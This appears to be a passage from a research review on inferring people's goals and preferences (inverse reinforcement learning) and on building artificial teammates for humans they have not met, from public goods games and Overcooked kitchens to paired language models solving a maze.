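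The result for the softmax rule is encouraging. People clearly don't follow the rule exactly, but an analyst who uses it can still learn what is best for them if she has the discount factor and the environment right. But in a team, the environment includes the partner. If the analyst thinks Dana expected Luis to come, when Dana didn't, the analyst is wrong about what Dana expected her actions to lead to. Using the softmax rule then doesn't ensure that the analyst learns what is best for Dana.

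These standards are all-or-nothing, but a small error, such as a γ of 0.89 instead of 0.90, would presumably do little harm. The 2024 paper therefore adds ways to measure how far apart two reward functions are. It also argues that no model of human choice will ever be completely right, since a full account would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. For example, people don't discount the future according to the usual formula, and many dislike risk. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested several models from psychology and found that the wrong model of choice can produce large errors in the estimated rewards, and that a better model reduces them.

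### Teammates who are still learning

Most methods assume that the person whose behaviour was recorded already knew what to do, but people in a new team are often still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries films of several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. A service that treated the early choices as settled preferences would misjudge their taste.

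In their model, a learner chooses repeatedly and gets a reward each time, while an analyst sees only the choices. They prove results for two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner loses less and less per choice, on average, compared with someone who took the best action from the start. An analyst can identify the learner's favourite option by assuming it is the last one they chose. But no method can recover how much they value the other options. Someone who loves soup and hates everything else could order it every day without regret, but so could someone who likes everything on the menu equally, so an analyst couldn't tell them apart by their orders.

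The other kind of learner applies the softmax rule to their current estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the true ones. This learner continues to make some inferior choices, and how often they make each one shows how much they value it. The analyst counts how often the learner took each action over the whole record, then inverts the softmax rule to estimate the rewards. The early choices are misleading, but they matter less as the record grows.

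Suppose a new colleague can do a job in two ways, one worth 2 more to her than the other, and β = 1. She picks at random for her first 20 tries because she doesn't know which is better, and after that she knows. The analyst would estimate the gap at about 0.8 from 40 tries, 1.7 from 200, and very nearly 2 from 2,000.

So the method works in the long run, but recordings of a new team cover the early period, when it works worst. The analyst must also know β. The paper contains proofs but no human data, and its learner works alone in an unchanging world. Dana's situation is harder because she is learning about Luis, who changes his behaviour as he learns about her.

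### Teammates who look only a few steps ahead

Some people pass up a distant rescue because they haven't thought that far ahead. Lowering the discount factor γ doesn't properly represent this, because any γ above 0 still gives some weight to a reward ten steps away, which someone looking only five steps ahead would not consider at all. How far ahead people look also varies from moment to moment, for instance with how much time they have.

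Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built this into a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In the standard version, one program imitates a person while another learns to distinguish the imitation from the person's actual behaviour, and training them against each other produces the reward function. Kim and colleagues instead trained four imitators for each person. All four share one reward function, but each adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards beyond that. Another program sets how much weight each imitator gets in each situation.

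The researchers applied the method to 52 people who guided a figure across busy roads in a simulator and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched what the person did in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
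| Mix of depths, fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, different in each situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth vary with the situation helped in both tasks, although in the crossing task a single limited depth already accounted for more than half of the improvement. Copying people's actions without estimating rewards still predicted those actions better. In the overtaking task, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as copying.

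The estimated rewards changed less than the predictions. For the same person, the new and standard methods' rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. The assumption about foresight may matter little for the rewards in these tasks, or both methods may make some of the same mistakes. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Kim and colleagues don't treat the estimates as the true rewards or apply them to other environments.

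The evidence that the method measures foresight is also weak. People whose estimated depth varied more tended to be less anxious (a correlation of −0.30), but the link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for task score. They suggest a better test would be putting people under time pressure to see whether the estimated depth falls. People did both tasks alone, so researchers would also have to check whether people look less far ahead when they must consider a stranger's next move.

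### Cooperation in the public goods game

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to people who really were deciding whether to cooperate. They combined earlier experiments with the public goods game, in which each player gets some tokens every round and decides how many to put into a shared pot:

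payoff = tokens kept + μ × all the tokens in the pot

The multiplier μ is less than 1, so a player always loses by contributing, while the group gains. With four players, ten tokens each and μ = 0.4, everyone earns 16 if they all contribute everything. If one player keeps her tokens, she earns 22 and the others earn 12 each.

People usually contribute a good deal at first and less as the rounds go by. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is kindness and how much is confusion about the rules. Earlier attempts to sort players into types labelled 16% to 32% of them "confused" or "other".

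Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions in two steps. The decisions came from 2,938 people, who played for 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds and saw the others' average contribution after each round.

Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players whose contributions followed a similar course. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two records until their shapes line up as closely as possible. A player who stops contributing in round 4 then counts as similar to one who stops in round 7, whereas a round-by-round comparison would make them look different in rounds 4 to 6. They used the same method to compare what the rest of each player's group had contributed, and settled on six clusters for each length of game.

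Second, they fitted a model in which a player has two hidden intentions, each with its own reward function, and may switch between them from one round to the next. The model estimates both reward functions, the chance of switching, and which intention was probably active in each round. The researchers labelled one intention cooperative and the other defecting after seeing how each related to players' contributions. Here the analyst looks for switches in the players' own intentions, whereas people in the card game that Philippe and colleagues studied had to detect them in somebody else.

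In the ten-round games, players fell into six clusters, some of them familiar. Players in one cluster contributed almost nothing throughout, and those in two others kept contributing a lot. Players in a fourth cooperated fully and then stopped abruptly, at any point in the game, while those in a fifth cut their contributions more gradually towards the end. Players in the sixth, whom Hausladen and colleagues call Switchers, raised and lowered their contributions repeatedly, with roughly a 50% chance of changing intention each round. Including similar clusters from the 7-round and 20-round games, the researchers classify 628 people (21.4%) as Switchers. They conclude that a brief defection often reverses by itself, so partners should be patient and not retaliate at once.

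### Switching, confusion or learning

A confused player who picks contributions at random would look much the same. Her contributions would be high in some rounds and low in others, with no connection between rounds. Under the model, she would appear to change intention about half the time. Hausladen and colleagues say that a switching rate near 50% indicates a distinct way of making decisions and not noise, but noise would produce the same rate. Their own appendix describes the switchers' choices as highly random. Switchers also responded less to what others contributed, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 for other players.

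The statistics don't favour two intentions as clearly as the paper suggests. Adding the second intention improved predictions of new data, but it raised the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complexity and should fall when an addition is worthwhile. The cluster is also loose. In the ten-round games, its members were on average no closer to one another than to the nearest other cluster, so the 21.4% figure depends a good deal on where the researchers set the cluster boundaries.

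Learning could also explain the pattern. Switchers were less common in longer games. They made up 41% of players when the game had 7 rounds, 34% when it had 10 and 10% when it had 20, and there were none when it had 30. If switching were a lasting trait, the length of the game shouldn't matter so much. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people are unsure at first and settle down with experience. That is plausible, but the games also differed in group size and rules. The 7-round games, which supplied 456 of the 628 Switchers, had groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, while the longer games had groups of three to five. In a group of 100, one person's contribution hardly changes the average, so players learn little about how others respond to them. The 20-round games also allowed players to punish one another.

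The model can't represent learning or planning for the end of the game, so it treats both as changes of intention. It describes each round only by what the others contributed, without the round number, and uses a γ of 0.99 for everyone. If a selfish player contributes early to keep the others contributing and stops near the end, the model interprets this as a switch from cooperating to defecting, even though her goal never changed. As with impatient Dana, a wrong assumption about how someone chooses distorts the estimate of what they want.

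The advice to be patient may still be sound, for a different reason. If a player has a 48% chance of switching in either direction, she will cooperate next round 48% of the time after defecting and 52% of the time after cooperating. Her last move, whether cooperation or defection, barely helps predict her next one, so a defection is a poor reason to give up on her. But since Switchers hardly react to others, patience probably won't make them more reliable. The study didn't test whether patient players earned more, and players in these games couldn't be patient with anyone in particular because they based their decisions on the group's average.

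Hausladen and colleagues' data could help to separate the explanations. If people switch while they are learning, players in the 30-round games should switch often in the first seven rounds and less later. Clusters based on whole games would hide this pattern. Testing for confusion would require a new experiment, in which some people play with computer partners that gain nothing from the pot. Since contributions in that version benefit no other person, anyone whose contributions rise and fall just as much is not switching between kindness and selfishness.

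## Artificial teammates for people they have not met

An artificial teammate has to understand its partner while they work together, unlike an analyst, who can replay a recording for months. It doesn't always need to know the partner's reward function. For example, if a kitchen robot can tell that the person beside it is about to fetch the plates, it can chop the onions instead. Researchers can therefore ask whether an agent that infers its partner's goals gets more done than one that uses a simpler method.

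### From lists of types to copies of oneself

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent ready for ad hoc teamwork with many types of teammate.

In one common approach, described in a survey by Mirsky and colleagues, the designer gives the agent a list of possible teammate types, each with its own policy. The agent then uses inverse planning to infer its teammate's type rather than a goal. One research group took its types from many students' submissions for an assignment.

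Other researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a task many times and learns to repeat whatever earned it reward. The most convenient training partner is a copy of the same program, which is called self-play. However, two copies can settle on habits that suit them but that no newcomer would expect. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed that self-play is poor preparation for working with people. In a simplified *Overcooked*, self-play agents did very well with their own copies. With a program that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that program. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

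*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when a person breaks those habits by leaving plates on several counters, the agents stop making progress, even in the simplest kitchen. Some stand in a corner, and others keep picking up an onion and putting it back. Agents that had trained with a model of human play had the same trouble.

Researchers now usually train an agent with many different partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. Only one, which had trained on a range of conventions, beat the average score that people got with an expert human partner.

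### Matching a partner to a familiar group

An agent that has to suit every partner in the pool may settle on a routine that suits them all tolerably and none of them well. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train several specialists instead:

1. Train a pool of ten partners, with different extra rewards so that they develop different habits.
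2. Group the partners that play alike.
3. Train one specialist for each group.
4. During a game, work out which group the new partner resembles, and let that specialist play.

To measure how alike two partners are, the researchers swap their usual teammates:

similarity = total score of the two swapped pairs / total score of the two original pairs

If two pairs of cooks score 100 each, and the swapped pairs score 60 and 80, the similarity is 140 / 200, or 0.7.

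The agent then has to recognise which group its partner belongs to. For each group, a neural network learns to predict which of 44 intentions a partner has, such as picking up an onion from the pile. A general network learns to do the same from all the groups together. The agent chooses the group whose network has made predictions closest to the general network's so far. At the start of a game, the agent has no evidence about its partner, so it picks a specialist at random.

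Ni and colleagues tested this method in seven kitchens with ten new partners. In six kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't, it did at least as well as a single agent trained on the whole pool. It also had a higher average score than the other methods. In the hardest kitchen, its lead over the single agent grew as the pool expanded from 5 partners to 75. All the partners were programs, and the new ones came from the same kind of training as the pool, so they were much more familiar than a person would be.

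Adapting to the partner clearly helped, but inferring intentions may not have been essential. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions, the average score fell only slightly. As with the two people carrying desks, predicting well what the partner will do next may be nearly as useful as inferring what the partner wants.

### Estimating what a partner can do

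Tisnikar and colleagues built an agent that knows the goal and has to find out what its partner can do. In their simulated flat, a robot and a person tidy up together. The robot keeps a list of 20 abilities the person may or may not have, such as picking things up in the bathroom.

After each task, the robot makes 500 guesses at the full list of the person's abilities. For each guess, it plans how the pair would have done the task, and it keeps the guess if the plan resembles what happened. If more than half of the guesses it has kept include an ability, the robot assumes the person has it. This approximates Bayes' rule without calculating the probability of the observed actions under every possible list.

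After five tasks, the robot's list was almost free of errors. The share of its actions that the simulated person had to correct fell from about 75% to under 30% for a person with most abilities, and to under 5% for one with few. The robot outperformed one that assumed its partner could do everything and another that assumed its partner had only the abilities it had seen.

In *Overcooked*, the agent learned to give its simulated partners far fewer jobs they couldn't do, but it needed almost as many corrections as before with two of the three kinds of partner. There are often several equally good ways to make a dish, so knowing that a partner can chop isn't enough to predict whether they will.

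The problem was harder with real people. Fifteen people played 225 games in which the rules took away some of their abilities, and the researchers later ran the method on the recordings. The agent rejected nearly all its guesses because people rarely did the task the way the planner predicted, so the researchers wrote a second version. It compares the recording with up to 50 different plans for each guess and keeps the guess if any plan is similar.

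| What the person could not do | Abilities judged wrongly, one plan per guess | Abilities judged wrongly, many plans per guess |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| Cut food or deliver dishes | 75% | 39% |
| Handle plates or deliver dishes | 46% | 27% |

The second version is much better than the first but still not good. People in the first and last rows lacked three of the ten abilities, so an agent that assumed they could do everything would have been wrong about 30% of those abilities. The assistant in these games also followed a fixed policy, so the study doesn't show whether better estimates would have helped anyone cook. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating abilities and preferences together.

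### Partner models that nobody designed

An agent may not need a special component to model its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent neural network, which updates its memory at every step, to make soup with many different partners. They rewarded it only for making soup and did not explicitly train it to model its partners.

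The partners, which were also programs, differed in how fast they could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving. The network could decide at any moment which job its partner should do. It made more soup than either a network without a memory or one that had trained with only one partner, even when the partners' speeds were new to it. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at.

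To find out what the network remembered, the researchers recorded its memory while it worked with 46 partners in five kitchens. They then trained linear probes, which estimate a partner's speed from a weighted sum of the numbers in the memory. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the network saw more of its partner. In a plot that placed similar memory states close together, partners with similar strengths also tended to be close together.

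A network that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't choose their jobs held much less information about their speeds, even less than the network that had trained with one partner. This makes sense, because remembering that someone serves quickly is of little use if you can't ask them to serve.

The network could also update its memory. In another test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game with one who had the opposite strengths. The network moved the new partner to the other job, soup production recovered, and the network's memory came to resemble its usual state with that kind of partner.

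A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The sensible job assignments are better evidence of use. Probes also found some information about partners' speeds in the memory of the network that trained with one partner, although its training did not require it to tell partners apart. Some of what the probes detect may therefore be a by-product of what had happened in the kitchen, such as how much soup was waiting.

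The study had no human partners and no competing system that explicitly inferred anything about its partner, so it can't show which approach works better. The network also learned about speeds, which are abilities, not goals. It controlled its partner's job, which ad hoc teamwork normally rules out. A person would choose her own jobs, and the network might then have much less reason to learn about her. It could influence her only indirectly, for example by leaving chopped onions where she can reach them.

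### When the partner wants something else

In all these kitchens, both cooks get the same reward. The definition of ad hoc teamwork allows teammates to have their own objectives, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that the vast majority of studies don't use this freedom. A shared reward is convenient because researchers can use one score both to train an agent and to compare it with others. The agent also doesn't have to learn what its partner wants, only how the partner goes about getting it.

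That is accurate enough for some jobs, but it can lead an agent to hinder the person it works with. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Someone who dislikes onions might still collect only tomatoes. An agent whose training partners all made onion soup would spoil that person's plan, even though it is doing what earns the most reward in the game.

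Taylor-Davies and colleagues let the partners' goals differ. In one of their games, two agents on a grid can earn 1 point by meeting in a corner, but each agent values only some of the corners. Either agent can instead earn 0.2 points by going to the centre alone. An agent should head for a corner that both value, or for the centre if there is no such corner.

The GRILL method learns separately which goal to pursue and how to pursue it. An agent can reach a corner the same way whoever its partner is, so only the choice of goal has to depend on the partner. In a harder game about collecting fruit, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals over 90% of the time, while the rival methods' agents often collected fruit that was worth nothing to them. GRILL still missed some chances to cooperate when the agents' goals overlapped.

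The agents could see a cue to their partner's goals, and the researchers varied how reliable the cue was. They also tested a version of GRILL with an extra component that learns to predict the partner's actions. The table shows how much this component added to the average score in the fruit game.

| Cue to the partner's goals | Gain from modelling the partner |
|---|---|
| Nearly accurate | 5.5% |
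| Very noisy | 95.2% |
| None | 142.6% |

Modelling a partner therefore matters most when the agent can't directly see what the partner wants, as Luis couldn't with Dana. However, the component predicts actions, so the result doesn't show that an agent needs to infer goals explicitly. The component also doesn't estimate how much the partner values each thing, which MIRL-ToM is meant to do. The study had no human participants.

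### Agents that behave like people

In November 2026, two studies tested agents with human partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agent coped in 100 new kitchens, where agents trained in only one kitchen failed. Seventy-three people also played with it and five other agents in random order, and the paper reports that it coordinated with people better than the others did. The study compared training methods, so it provides little evidence about goal inference.

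bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, had 62 students herd three to five computer-generated cows into a circle, each with one of three artificial partners. All three partners moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose the next cow:

- The heuristic agent followed rules taken from human play. It preferred cows at a small angle from its own position, nearer to itself and further from its partner. If two cows were nearly in line with the circle, it fetched the further one first and collected the other on the way.
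- The self-play agent learned by playing with copies of itself.
- The human-sensitive agent learned by playing with the heuristic agent.

The researchers measured how closely each agent resembled people who had played the same game in human pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the heuristic agent's paths scored 0.07 higher than the human-sensitive agent's and 0.12 higher than the self-play agent's. The heuristic agent also chose cows in the most human-like way, especially when there were five cows.

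The heuristic agent had a large advantage in this comparison because its rules came from people playing the same kind of game. The study also doesn't compare how quickly the teams finished, and people may work well with a partner who herds differently. The students' own paths were about equally typical with either agent. Their choices differed only in games with five cows, where students with the heuristic agent chose more typically than students with the human-sensitive one.

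So simple rules produced more human-like behavior than learned policies, but none of the three agents explicitly inferred its partner's goals. Researchers may not be able to write such rules for more complicated tasks, and bin Kamruddin and colleagues think learned policies could be more practical for those tasks.

### What people think the agent is doing

A human partner also tries to understand the agent. Suppose a person and a robot need a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire, and each must fetch one. The hydrant is the tool nearest to the person. A robot that predicts she will take the nearest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If it accounts for the fact that she is watching, it can head for the hydrant and rely on her to fetch the extinguisher.

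This example comes from *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), which tested the idea in a small grid game. The person could reach a blue star or a blue triangle, and the agent a green star or a green triangle. The two couldn't talk, and they earned points if they reached the same shape without bumping into each other.

The researchers first had 190 people play with assigned goals to learn how people move. A model based on the shortest path predicted 45% of their moves, while a program trained to copy them predicted 79%. The researchers then modelled a person who uses Bayes' rule to guess the agent's goal and expects the agent to move as people do. This is a form of inverse planning that uses a copy of human behaviour instead of a rational planner.

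They trained one agent to play with simulated people who only followed habits, and another to play with simulated people who also inferred its goal. These are some of the average scores from 10,000 simulated games:

| Simulated person | Self-play agent | Agent that expects habits only | Agent that expects the person to infer its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows habits only | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
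| Infers the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

An agent that expects people to infer its goal from its moves does worse if they don't. Yu and colleagues therefore assigned 400 people to each play with one of five agents, including two that had trained with varied pools of partners. The agent that expected people to infer its goal did significantly better than the other four.

This is good evidence that modelling how people infer an agent's goal can improve teamwork with real people, at least in a game with two possible goals. The result is surprising because people were poor at guessing the agent's goal in this game. In a separate experiment with 300 people, those who watched an ordinary agent make four to eight moves guessed correctly only 55% to 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. People did much better when the researchers had trained the agent to make its goal clear.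 An agent that has learned to expect people to watch its moves probably chooses clearer ones too. Most of the human workers who had to show a fetcher where they were going didn't choose clearer moves unless instructed to, so it may be useful to have the agent do this instead.

### Language models as partners

Language models can discuss a task with their partner, which should make working together easier. *The Collaboration Gap* tested this with 32 models and no people. Each model in a pair got the same maze with a different half of the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single model got both half-maps and solved the maze alone.

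Almost all the models did significantly worse with an identical copy of themselves than they did alone. Having the information split across two maps can't fully explain this, because the models that worked alone had the same two maps. Both partners knew the goal, so neither had to infer it, but they often failed to establish common ground. In one game, a model gave positions as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order.

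The opening message made a large difference. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair got on average 77% of the way to the goal if o3 spoke first and 62% if the weaker model did. Two weak models did much better when o3 wrote just their opening message. Bringing o3 in after they had been talking for a while helped less, perhaps because it tended to adopt their way of describing the maze. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

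A more recent approach uses coding agents, which are language models that write and test software, to write the teammate's program. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tests such programs in a newer version of *Overcooked*, compares them with self-play and two other training methods, and concludes that they can coordinate with partners they haven't met. In one condition, the coding agent was told only to maximise the score with a copy of its own program, the same aim that worked badly for Carroll and colleagues' agents. Perhaps separate coding agents write compatible programs because they have learned similar ideas about how people share a kitchen. But the programs played only with other programs, so the results don't show how well they would work with people.
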